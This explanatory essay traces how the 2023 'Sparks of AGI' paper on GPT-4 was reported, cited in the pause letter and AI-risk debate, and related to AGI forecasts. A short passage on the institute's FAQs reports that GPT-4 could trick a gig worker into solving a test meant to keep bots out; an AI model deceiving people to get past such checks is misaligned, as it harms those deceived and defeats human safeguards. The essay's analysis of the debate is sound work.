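# The influence of the "Sparks of AGI" paper on AGI forecasts, hype and the 2023 debate about AI risk

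## What did the "Sparks of AGI" paper claim, and how did the press report it?

*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), a 155-page paper by Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, argued that OpenAI's AI system GPT-4 was an early, incomplete form of artificial general intelligence. Its fourteen authors worked at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. Newspapers reported the claim, critics attacked it, and it became part of that year's debate about AI risk. It is hard to say how much of this the paper caused, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 to the public about a week earlier, and some of the reaction attributed to the paper may have been a reaction to the model.

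GPT-4 is a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. It writes by making that prediction over and over. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can, but researchers have never agreed on a more exact definition. "Sparks of AGI" was a preprint, meaning it was posted publicly before any journal or conference had reviewed it.

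OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The Microsoft group had by then had six months with an unrestricted version, according to BigDATAwire's *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023). Sébastien Bubeck, the lead author, presented the findings at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; Karlstad University's *Is ChatGTP intelligent?* dates the talk to 22 March. The paper was online by 23 March, the day the company released a podcast episode about it, Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023). The Future of Life Institute's open letter asking for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems appeared before the end of the month.

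### The claim and its hedge

"Sparks of AGI" made the central claim that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system, as quoted in the newsletter *The Memo* (lifearchitect, 2023). The paper used "AGI" to mean systems with broad intelligence, including the ability to reason, plan and learn from experience, at or above human level.

"Sparks of AGI" then qualified its claim of progress toward AGI, in a passage quoted by Sharick (2023) in *Paper Review*, a set of slides from Temple University. The claim did not mean that GPT-4 came close to doing everything a human can do, which the paper called one of the usual definitions of AGI, or that it had inner motivation and goals. The paper also said it was unclear how far GPT-4 could plan, and that learning from experience was arguably missing altogether, because the model does not keep updating itself,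 although it can learn within a session.

GPT-4 falls short of the definition in "Sparks of AGI" by the paper's own account. It lacked one of the three abilities listed there, and the team could not confirm that it had another. The paper's claim therefore depends heavily on the word "incomplete." The Decoder, a news site about AI, concluded that the team was claiming that GPT-4 shows more general intelligence than older models, which is a much smaller claim than the title suggests and much easier to defend.

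### Eggs and unicorns

Researchers usually measure an AI system with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Bubeck said on Microsoft Research's podcast that his team wanted a different approach because OpenAI had not told them what text it had trained GPT-4 on, so the questions might have been in its training data. He gave the example of a code that Google had hidden in its BIG-bench test suite to detect such leaks, which GPT-4 could reproduce. Exams written for people had a different flaw. GPT-4 outscored every human user of one website's mock interview for Amazon engineers, but Bubeck thought it misleading to conclude that Amazon could hire it, since such tests are designed for candidates who can remember their work from one day to the next.

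"Sparks of AGI" described its approach as closer to psychology than to machine learning. The team made up tasks that were unlikely to be in GPT-4's training data and examined its responses closely.

The best-known trial in "Sparks of AGI" was a question about how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable manner. Bubeck read out two answers on *Greetings, People Of Earth*, a June 2023 episode of the radio program This American Life. ChatGPT, the older system, put the bottle down first, balanced the nail on it and set the eggs on top of the nail. GPT-4 laid the book flat and spaced the eggs on it in a three-by-three square, then added the laptop, the bottle and finally the nail, which stood point up on the bottle cap.

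Bubeck called this "absolutely the right answer." Fox Business' *Microsoft researchers say GPT-4 shows 'sparks' of human-level performance* includes a longer extract with a mistake in it. According to GPT-4's explanation, the nail's sharp tip would keep it from rolling or sliding off the bottle, which makes no sense because the tip is pointing up. Both believers and skeptics could cite the answer, since the plan is sensible but one of the reasons for it is wrong.

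GPT-4's drawing of a unicorn is better evidence. Bubeck asked the model to draw one in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams in mathematical documents, because he was fairly sure that nobody had ever put a TikZ unicorn online. The code produced a crude animal with an oval body, rectangles for legs and a small yellow triangle for a horn. Ece Kamar, a co-author, suspected that the model had memorized one, so the researchers deleted the lines that drew the horn and turned the animal to face the other way. When they gave the altered code to a fresh session and asked it to add the horn back, GPT-4 put the horn on the head.

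A memorized picture would have been little help with that second task, because the model had to work out from the code alone which shape was the head before it could place the horn. However, a single success doesn't show how often the model would fail.

Both trials involved a disagreement about what understanding is. Ronen Eldan, another co-author, told This American Life that he at first thought these models were bluffing. His wife, a psychologist, can keep up a conversation with a mathematician for a couple of minutes by using phrases she has overheard, and he assumed that GPT-4 was doing the same and would soon give itself away. After many days of discussing high-level mathematics with it, he stopped expecting that. "Sparks of AGI" expresses the hope that readers will wonder "how much more there is to true understanding than on-the-fly improvisation." Sharick agreed that GPT-4 could do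 more tasks than its predecessors, and do them better, but denied that its way of solving them was an example of intelligence.

### The limits the authors admitted

"Sparks of AGI" reported many failures. GPT-4 made up facts. It gave gate C2 as the location of the McDonald's at Seattle's airport, but the restaurant is at B3. It also made mistakes in calculations such as 116 × 114 + 178 × 157, although its accuracy rose when the prompt told it to write out every step. The paper rated its mathematics far below expert level and described its patterns of intelligence overall as "decidedly not human-like."

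Planning was a more serious problem, which Bubeck attributed to the way the model produces text. A person asked which single digit to change in a correct calculation to get a different total tries one digit, checks the result, and tries another. GPT-4 would name a digit more or less at random. Its wrong answer then became part of the text it was continuing, and it would try to justify the mistake. "Sparks of AGI" distinguished tasks that can be done steadily, a word or sentence at a time, from tasks that need a sudden idea before any progress is possible. Step-by-step prompting did not reliably help GPT-4 with the second kind.

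Bubeck named one more frontier, proving theorems that humans do not know how to prove, and said that crossing it would leave no ambiguity. He has since moved to OpenAI, according to the Computer History Museum's *Sébastien Bubeck*. In The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, he and a colleague still describe mathematics as the key test. By then AI models had advanced to research mathematics, and Bubeck said they were helping Fields Medal winners with their daily work.

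### How Microsoft presented the paper

Bubeck made stronger claims on the podcast than the paper did. He called GPT-4 "absolutely superhuman at coding," whereas "Sparks of AGI" said that it compared well with the average software engineer on short, focused programs and sometimes produced code that did not run. He said it wrote as well as some of the best authors. He also proposed a "physics of AGI" because, he said, "we are really seeing this general intelligence now."

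In the same recording, Bubeck also gave the clearest qualification of the AGI claim, so a journalist could have quoted him in support of either reading. The host, Ashley Llorens, distinguished lowercase "agi", meaning intelligence that is more general, from capitalized "AGI", the goal of the field. Bubeck agreed that GPT-4 belonged in the lowercase category because it could not remember the previous day's session or easily learn new concepts. He thought it would qualify as capitalized AGI if it gained those two abilities.

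The newsletter lifearchitect reported on 24 March that the paper had originally been titled *First Contact With an AGI System* and that Microsoft had changed the name before release. If the report is right, the published title was the more cautious of the two. The newsletter offered no proof, but Bubeck certainly used the phrase "first contact" himself. On 25 April he gave a lecture at the University of Washington titled *First Contact* (2023), on whether artificial intelligence "has arrived."

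### The New York Times article

The paper reached a much wider public on 16 May 2023, when the New York Times ran Cade Metz's article *Microsoft Says New A.I. Shows Signs of Human Reasoning*, which the Khaleej Times reprinted in full. Metz opened with the egg-stacking problem and the researchers' surprise at the answer. He described Microsoft as the first major technology company to release a paper making such a bold claim, thereby attributing the claim to the company as much as to its fourteen researchers. He left open whether the industry was building something akin to human intelligence or some of its brightest people were letting their imaginations get the best of them. He added that claims about AGI can wreck a computer scientist's reputation.

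Metz's main source was Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division and a co-author, who said that he had begun as a skeptic and had moved to "frustration, annoyance, maybe even fear." According to the radio program, GPT-4 answered a school biology question at an early demonstration and then explained its answer, repeatedly using the word "because." Lee thought of such systems as correlation machines and could not see how one could be following cause and effect. Metz reported Lee's change of mind but not that, months after the demonstration, Lee was still unwilling to say that GPT-4 truly understands anything.

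Bubeck and Lee also told Metz that they had been unsure how to describe the system's behavior, and that they chose the published title, "Sparks of AGI", because they thought it would capture the imagination of other researchers. This helps their critics' case, since it means they picked the phrase at least partly for its appeal.

Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University made the sharpest criticism in the article. He called the paper an example of big companies "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches," and pointed out that "Sparks of AGI" concedes in its introduction that its approach is subjective and informal. That concession is candid, but it doesn't answer Sap's complaint that a 155-page paper lends scientific standing to something closer to a collection of striking anecdotes. Microsoft had also invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Kamar, a member of the team, acknowledged that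 the behaviors they had seen were "not always consistent."

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, accepted that systems like GPT-4 were powerful but thought it unclear whether anything like human reasoning produced their text. She also objected to treating AI and people as contestants on a game show. Bubeck's view was closer to hers than the article suggests. He had said on the podcast that GPT-4's intelligence was clearly not human-like, and had called anthropomorphizing the system a big danger. They disagreed about whether such output counts as intelligence at all. Other researchers told Metz that general intelligence requires familiarity with the physical world, which GPT-4 in theory lacked. The egg puzzle was supposed to test that familiarity, and Bubeck saw no problem with a general intelligence that existed only in the digital world.

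The most damaging point in Metz's article was that outside experts could not verify the paper's claims. The team had tested an early version of GPT-4, before OpenAI fine-tuned it to avoid hate speech, misinformation and other unwanted output, and Microsoft said the public version was less powerful. Anyone could type the egg question into the public GPT-4, but a poor answer would have proved little, because Microsoft could reply that the version it tested was better.

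### What was lost as the claim spread

Metz's headline does not match his article, in which nobody from Microsoft speaks of "human reasoning." The phrase appears when Metz writes that such systems at times "seem to mimic" it and at other times seem terribly dense, and again when he reports Gopnik's doubts. He does not quote the paper's phrase "early (yet still incomplete)," but his own wording, a step toward AGI, also makes clear that the system falls short of AGI. He defines AGI as a machine that can do anything the human brain can do. "Sparks of AGI" expressly states that it does not claim GPT-4 comes close to that, but Metz's definition is not misleading as long as "a step toward" precedes it.

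Those words were easy to drop in retellings. PYMNTS's *Microsoft’s ‘General Artificial Intelligence’ Claims Spark Debate* began by stating that Microsoft "says its artificial intelligence (AI) can reason the way humans do." It then said the paper argued that the company had a system that demonstrates AGI, and included Metz's definition of the term. Together, these statements came very close to the claim the authors had disowned, though PYMNTS did keep Sap's objection. HotHardware's *Microsoft Researchers Claim ChatGPT AI Is Showing Signs Of Human Reasoning* named the wrong product in its headline, but it told readers that the study had not been peer-reviewed. Metz had only mentioned "an internet research repository."

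Press coverage had begun to drift from the paper's claims before the Times article. On 26 March the commentary site Hot Air ran *Latest ChatGPT showing "sparks" of human intelligence* (2023), though the text under the headline stressed the word "sparks" and quoted the paper's description of "only a first step." A day later *Microsoft Boasts About Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on the business site Leaders, opened by presenting ChatGPT as the beginning of AGI and noted further down that much of the paper dealt with limitations. The Decoder did better than either by printing the paper's disclaimer about human abilities and motives at length, and it added that the work was good publicity for GPT-4 in any case.

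Press reports mostly kept the paper's hedges in the body but dropped them at the top. Fox Business, writing after Metz, quoted the central sentence with its parenthesis intact, though it misdated the paper to April and turned AGI into "human-level performance" in the headline. Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023) used the paper's own definition of AGI instead of Metz's, but told readers that by Microsoft's account GPT-4 had climbed several rungs higher than anyone thought. On 24 May the Genetic Literacy Project, a site that reposts science journalism, republished part of Metz's article under a new headline, which began *Microsoft claims that its AI has achieved human reasoning skills* (2023) and ended with critics who thought the scientists were kidding themselves. The new headline acknowledged the dispute but changed "shows signs of" to "has achieved."

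## How was the paper used in the 2023 arguments over AI risk and hype?

The Sparks paper entered the argument over AI risk days after it appeared, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, cited it in a footnote to its open letter calling for a six-month pause, known as the pause letter. The letter did not depend on the citation, and the best-known warning that followed it, in May, had no citations. Critics of AGI hype made more use of the paper, because they saw it as an example of what was wrong with corporate AI research.

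### The argument of the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) begins by claiming that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks to society. One footnote lists twelve books and papers in support, and another cites press interviews with the heads of OpenAI and DeepMind. The institute then argues that nobody is planning for such systems with the care they require, and that laboratories are in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their creators cannot understand, predict or reliably control.

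So far the argument concerns a kind of system that might not exist yet. The institute then applied it to current systems, writing that "Contemporary AI systems are now becoming human-competitive at general tasks." Footnote 3 cites the Sparks paper and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) for this claim. The institute went on to ask whether people should automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace them, risk losing control of civilization, or let machines flood their information channels with propaganda. It held that unelected technology leaders should not make those decisions, and that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable.

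OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems. The institute replied, "That point is now," and called for a public and verifiable six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, with a government moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. It wanted developers and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, while policymakers set up regulators, tracked large pools of computing power and made developers liable for harm.

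### How much rested on footnote 3

Many people already accepted that advanced AI might be dangerous one day. The institute had to show that the danger was close enough to justify stopping. Footnote 3 contains the only evidence it cited about what existing systems could do.

OpenAI's technical report said that GPT-4 performed at a human level on various professional and academic tests, including a simulated bar exam on which it scored around the top 10% of test takers, but was "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios." Citing only this report, the institute could fairly have written that AI systems were becoming competitive with people at exams. Bubeck's team had deliberately gone beyond exams, so the Sparks paper better supports the institute's word "general."

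Not all four of the institute's questions depended on generality. A system that writes fluently can produce propaganda, whatever else it can do. For the effect on jobs, the institute had already listed a separate study of the labor market. Generality matters more for the questions about replacement and loss of control, since a program that can only pass exams seems unlikely to outsmart humanity. Even there, the worry was about GPT-4's successors. In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) quote Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who advised on the draft. He granted that GPT-4 was limited in forming and carrying out complex plans, but argued that it was hard to say later versions would be. Struckman and Kupiec also give independent evidence of a race. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had announced that "a race starts today" when the company launched its ChatGPT-powered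 search engine.

Without the Sparks paper, the letter would lose its best citation for the adjective "human-competitive", but its case for a pause would be only somewhat weaker. The institute did not call GPT-4 an early AGI, as the paper had suggested it could be, and the term appears in the body of the letter only where the institute describes OpenAI's statement.

The dates suggest that the citation was a late addition. The public saw the letter about a week after 22 March, the publication date on the Future of Life Institute's website. The 155-page paper was online by 23 March, so the institute would have had only hours to read and cite it if the letter had been finished on the earlier date. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in a reply to the letter, dated it to Tuesday 28 March, and Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported it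 in Fortune at 6:34 the next morning. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) mention an embargo, which someone broke by sharing the letter on social media. The institute has used an early date at least once since: its call for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans, is dated 22 September 2025, but Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) reported it as news a month later.

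The institute probably settled the letter's text or began to circulate it on 22 March. Struckman and Kupiec write that the letter collected hundreds of experts' signatures "weeks before" publication. That can hardly mean more than two weeks, since the letter treats GPT-4 as the newest system. Still, some of those experts may well have signed before "Sparks of AGI" was public, in which case the paper cannot have been their reason for signing.

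### What the letter was for

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and the institute's president, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause. He had sensed much anxiety among people who kept quiet for fear of being called Luddites, and he mainly wanted to make the conversation legitimate. By that measure he thought the letter was an overwhelming success, pointing to the Senate hearings that followed.

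Tegmark credited GPT-4 with creating the moment and did not mention the Sparks paper. He said most experts had thought that an AGI able to master language and common knowledge well enough to fool a human was decades away, "and then GPT-4 gave us that." His wording is bolder than the paper's, which included the qualifiers "early" and "incomplete." Someone who had used GPT-4 could evidently reach such a view without the paper. But the omission is not strong evidence, because the interview was short and edited, and Albergotti did not ask about the paper.

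The same omission is more telling in the Future of Life Institute's FAQs, published on 31 March, because they answered the charge that its letter fueled AI hype. The institute replied that current systems were "becoming quite general," the claim footnote 3 supports, but did not cite the paper again. It told readers who still thought AGI was hype, "That's OK," and offered examples that do not depend on AGI. Researchers had shown that a model for designing drugs could design biochemical weapons instead, and OpenAI had documented how GPT-4 could trick a gig worker into solving a test meant to keep bots out.

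Many of the signatories did not share the letter's more dramatic fears either. Struckman and Kupiec, two MIT students, emailed 143 early signatories, heard from 37 and interviewed 21. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not envision the letter's apocalyptic scenario. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed to state publicly that AI was too important to leave to the free market. The sample is small and was chosen partly for convenience, but it shows that signing the letter did not necessarily mean endorsing footnote 3.

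Their study does mention Bubeck, but for a different reason. Russell had asked him whether GPT-4 had developed its own internal goals and was pursuing them when it chose its outputs. Bubeck answered, "We have no idea." Struckman and Kupiec, who mistake him for an OpenAI employee, say this admission underlies nearly every interviewee's concerns. The worry is about how little the developers understood, and it would be just as serious if GPT-4 were nowhere near AGI.

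### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement has a short preamble and a list of signatories, but no references. Its authority came from the signatories, who included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

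The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) added a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future, along with comparisons to the atomic bomb and COVID-19. The poll is evidence about public opinion, and neither page contains evidence, from the Sparks paper or elsewhere, about what AI systems could do.

The only visible link between the paper and the statement is Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, who was one of the paper's fourteen authors and signed the statement. He evidently saw no conflict between helping to announce sparks of AGI and warning about extinction, but his signature is not evidence that the paper persuaded anyone else.

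### Secrecy and the scientific format

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, attacked the paper almost as soon as it came out, calling it a press release "masquerading as science." He thought the central claim was silly because it was so open to interpretation that one could also call a calculator, or Apple's assistant Siri, an early and incomplete AGI. "Sparks of AGI" has a fair answer to this, because its definition depends on breadth. GPT-4 could write code, use code to draw and discuss mathematics, while a calculator does one kind of thing.

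Marcus's argument about secrecy is harder to answer. Because OpenAI kept the training data secret, outsiders could not rule out memorization, so Marcus argued that the claim that GPT-4 showed a form of general intelligence "literally cannot be tested with serious scrutiny." He compared OpenAI to Coca-Cola, saying he did not expect the company to publish its formula but did not give it scientific credit for the formula either.

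Bubeck's team had tried to avoid the problem by inventing tasks, such as the one with the altered unicorn. This is a reasonable method that other researchers could use. But Marcus, citing the computer scientist Ernest Davis, pointed out that OpenAI had begun adding users' experiments to its training material. An invented puzzle might therefore be new only the first time someone typed it in, which would make results hard to repeat.

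"Sparks of AGI" openly admits its informality, which is a good defense against the charge of disguise but doesn't help readers check the findings.

### The researchers who objected to being cited

The institute cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, in the letter's first footnote to support the sentence about the risks of "human-competitive intelligence." The paper's title refers to the idea that a language model strings words together from patterns in its training text without understanding what they mean.

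Gebru replied that one of the paper's main points was that it is harmful to claim that language models have such intelligence. "They basically say the opposite of what we say and cite our paper?" she wrote, in a post that ForkLog reproduced. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Marketplace's *Without AI regulation, the information apocalypse looms, expert says* (2023) that she agreed with some of the letter's policy ideas but objected to its "unhinged AI hype." According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, four of the paper's authors said in a joint statement that they welcomed the proposal to label synthetic media, which they had also proposed in 2021, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed it. In a passage quoted by Axbom (2023), they argued that inflated language leads people to trust the output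 of systems like ChatGPT uncritically, and to hold the machine responsible for what its builders do.

In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Tegmark defended the citations. He said that citing someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence," not that they endorse the letter. That rule is reasonable, but the institute broke it by citing Gebru and Bender for a sentence they rejected. Footnote 3 follows the rule, since researchers who had described GPT-4 as an early AGI would surely agree that AI systems were becoming human-competitive at general tasks.

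Some objectors thought the risks were real. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whom the institute had also cited, told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to worsen threats such as nuclear war and climate change. If she is right, the institute did not need to show that AI was approaching human ability, so it did not need footnote 3. The institute comes close to conceding this in its FAQs, which list discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power among the harms of AI "of any capacity."

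### "Junk science" and the "doomers"

Bender returned to the subject with Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, in *Scientific American*'s "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype." They described many publications from corporate laboratories as junk science that nobody can reproduce, that is shielded by trade secrecy, and whose tests do not measure what they are supposed to. Their examples were the Sparks paper and OpenAI's reports on GPT-4, the same pairing as in footnote 3. They wrote that "AI doomers" cite this material to direct the world's attention to a fantasy of machines destroying humanity and away from wrongful arrests, wage theft and housing discrimination.

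Hanna and Bender are right that the pause letter cites the paper. But the citation does not show that the people they call doomers depended on it, and the extinction statement suggests that they did not. Hanna and Bender also said that no one could test OpenAI's claim that its models solve problems absent from the training data, yet they were certain that such models cannot reason. If OpenAI's secrecy makes the ability impossible to confirm, it makes it equally hard to rule out. Their certainty looks wrong now that AI models work on research mathematics, but their complaint about secrecy still holds.

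A more general reply to the charge of junk science is that people can have good reason to issue a warning before anyone has a rigorous test. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told Reuters that it was sensible to consider events that seem unlikely but would be devastating. In the press release of May 2023, he pointed out that the public had paid no attention to pandemics before COVID-19 and argued that it was not too early to set up institutions for AI. This is persuasive for precautions that impose little burden. For more burdensome ones, such as a moratorium, people will want some evidence that the danger is near, so the weakness of the evidence starts to matter. The argument also defends the warning without defending the paper, since a warning can be reasonable even though the egg puzzle was not a rigorous test.

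In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry's power, wrote that AI companies constantly assert that AGI is "months or weeks away," citing a blog post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the Sparks paper. The Sparks paper called GPT-4 an incomplete AGI and set no date for a complete one, so it does not support AI Now's claim. The pause letter had similarly miscited a paper by Gebru's team.

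AI Now's larger argument does not depend on that citation. It held that talk of AGI keeps investment flowing, and that warnings about extinction have much the same effect because they also portray flawed products as immensely powerful. An obvious objection is that the pause letter asked the companies to stop, which seems unlikely to promote them. AI Now could respond that they did not stop. Six months after the letter, Albergotti reported that companies and consumers had accelerated their adoption of AI. That is consistent with AI Now's account, but equally consistent with people finding the products useful and ignoring the warning.

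### Marcus on both sides

Marcus denied that GPT-4 had much to do with AGI, but in the same post he demanded that Microsoft and OpenAI open their systems to scrutiny. Failing that, he wrote, "we must contemplate shutting these projects down." He treated the paper as evidence about the companies, which in his view were releasing powerful and unreliable products on a huge scale while making "unreviewed and unreviewable" claims about them. He wanted outsiders to have some say.

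Marcus also signed the pause letter, as he confirmed on the day it became public. He did not help draft it, and he asked how anyone would know what counted as more powerful than GPT-4 when OpenAI had published so little about it. The Future of Life Institute suggested measuring this by the amount of computation used in training. Marcus supported the spirit of the letter, but for a different reason from Tegmark's. NPR's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023) reported that he was worried about "mediocre AI" in wide use, including by criminals and terrorists, rather than about machines that improve themselves beyond human control.

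Two months later, Marcus did not sign the extinction statement. He told the Taipei Times (2023) that people were building AI systems they could not control very well, and that this posed many risks, though "maybe not literally existential" ones. Yet he was willing to work with people who thought otherwise. He wrote in *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together* that he and Hinton disagreed about whether neural networks understand anything, and probably about how close AGI was, but shared most of their concerns.

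Marcus later told IEEE Spectrum that the Sparks paper was one of the things that led him into policy work. It cannot have been the first, because he had decided in February 2023, a month before the paper appeared, to put most of his energy into the dangers of AI.

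## Did the paper change when people expected AGI?

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive, often called AGI timelines, moved much closer between early 2022 and the summer of 2023. Most of the change came before the Sparks paper appeared, and the later change is hard to separate from the effect of GPT-4 itself. These forecasts are a better test of the paper's influence than the arguments over the pause letter because they are numerical and dated.

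### Metaculus and its two questions

The most useful timelines for this question come from Metaculus, a public website that combines its users' predictions into one community forecast. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* explains that the site scores users on their accuracy, which encourages them to update their predictions when there is news. The headline figure is the median, the date by which the community thinks there is a 50% chance the event will have happened.

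Metaculus has two main questions about AGI, and neither asks whether a system shows "sparks." The weaker question, *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), requires a single system that can do four things:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges talk to a machine and a person and try to tell which is which
- score at least 90% on a version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences in which only common sense reveals what a pronoun refers to
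- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

The system has to be unified enough to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, so a bundle of specialized programs would not count. The stronger question requires a tougher, two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose the machine. It also requires expertise in many fields and enough skill with robotics to assemble a model car from instructions.

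A developer can settle the weaker question by credibly stating that its system meets the criteria. Bubeck's team never said that about GPT-4, so their paper could affect the forecast only indirectly, by persuading people that some system would meet the criteria sooner than they had expected.

### How much of the fall could belong to the paper?

The Decoder reported that the median forecast on the weaker question had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. On the stronger question, it had moved from mid-2057 to October 2031. The article is undated, but it mentions the Microsoft researchers' claim about GPT-4, so it must have appeared after the paper. It was out by 18 July, when Lifeboat (2023), a futurist site, reposted it.

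Ideally, we would compare the medians on 13 March 2023, the day before GPT-4's release, on 21 March, just before the Sparks paper came out, and a few weeks later. Without daily figures for March, we have to use the nearest dated reports. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the medians for 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) gives rough medians for 24 March 2023, a day or two after the Sparks paper came out.

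| Date of forecast | Weaker question | Stronger question | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring or summer 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| 24 March 2023 | a little over 2 years away | about 10 years away | Leong |
| Between late March and 18 July 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |

On the weaker question, the median fell by 16 years and 9 months in total, and it had already reached 2028 by the end of October 2022. Between 24 and 35 months of the fall, or 12% to 17%, came later, depending on which month of 2028 the median had reached. On the stronger question, the median fell by nearly 26 years, with about a third of the fall coming after October 2022.

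These shares are the most that the paper could account for, and its real share must be far smaller, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both released in the same months. Leong's figures from 24 March help to narrow it down, because few forecasters could have read the paper's 155 pages by then. They put the weaker median a little over two years away, in 2025, while The Decoder's figure is January 2026. So the weaker forecast seems to have moved slightly further away after the paper came out, the opposite of what one would expect if the paper had persuaded many forecasters.

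The stronger forecast kept moving earlier, from about 2033 to October 2031. This shift of roughly a year and a half was 6% of the total fall, and the paper explains at most part of it, since the pause letter and people's growing experience of GPT-4 also contributed.

This calculation measures net change, so it would miss an effect of the paper that other news canceled out. The number of forecasters on the weaker question also grew, from about 20 in 2020 to 747 by the time of The Decoder's article. The median date can move earlier because newcomers expect AGI sooner, even if nobody changes their mind, and a widely publicized paper might well attract such newcomers. But if it attracted many of them, they did not make the median on the weaker question earlier.

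### What forecasters said at the time

Leong posted his figures on LessWrong, a web forum where AI risk is a common topic, and commenters there also placed the turning point long before the paper. One of them, Gwern, noted that the stronger forecast had drifted later throughout 2021 and then dropped "like a stone" from about December. This puzzled him, because the impressive models he could think of, such as Google's PaLM, came out a few months after that. Another commenter thought the data too noisy to identify a month, but saw a very steep update in early 2022 and a relatively flat line since. In fact, the stronger median also fell by about seven years between October 2022 and March 2023. Still, the decline was clearly well under way a year before the paper came out.

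A third commenter fitted a straight line to the forecasts for the stronger question and extended it to find when the predicted date would match the current date. The result was October 2025 using the full history and Halloween 2023 using only data from 2022 onward. Both extrapolations were wrong, since the question is still open in December 2026.

The paper did come up when Leong posted the same figures on the Effective Altruism Forum. On 25 March a reader asked why anyone was still forecasting weak AGI, since the "sparks" Microsoft had claimed should already exceed it. Another replied that the forecasting question was about its specific criteria, and listed the four tests. The exchange shows that the paper changed what one reader thought "AGI" covered, but nobody in it changed a forecast.

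Others in the thread doubted the forecasts. One commenter quoted Metaculus's Brier scores, which average the squared gap between a forecast probability and what happened. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On AI questions, the Metaculus community scored 0.254 a year before the answers were known, which is no better than always answering 50%. This is weak evidence because it covers only 13 questions, but it is a reason not to treat a falling median as proof that AGI was getting closer.

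The Metaculus crowd was also unusual. Hadshar's article is about a 2022 tournament that included superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting shorter-term events. Their median was 2060 for a system harder to achieve than the one in Metaculus's weaker question and easier than the one in its stronger question. Metaculus's medians for those two questions were 2028 and 2040 at the time.

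### The surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed researchers before and after the paper came out. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), it contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and received 738 responses between 12 June and 3 August 2022. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) repeated the survey in October 2023 with authors from six venues and received 2,778 responses, a 15% response rate.

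Both surveys asked about "high-level machine intelligence," which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average reached 50%. That year moved from 2060 to 2047 in little more than a year, after moving by only one year in the previous six.

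The wording of the question strongly affects the answers in these surveys. In 2023, people who named a year for a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. Even 34 years is less than the combined 2022 figure of 37, so wording alone doesn't explain the shift. The wider range of venues doesn't seem to explain it either, since respondents from the two original conferences had very similar opinions to the rest.

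The surveys cannot show what caused the shift, because they were conducted more than a year apart and much else happened in between. Grace and colleagues list the releases of ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google's Bard and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, as well as two open letters about AI safety and the first moves toward regulation. To isolate the paper's effect, they would have needed to ask respondents whether they had read it, or to survey them during the week between GPT-4's release and the paper's.

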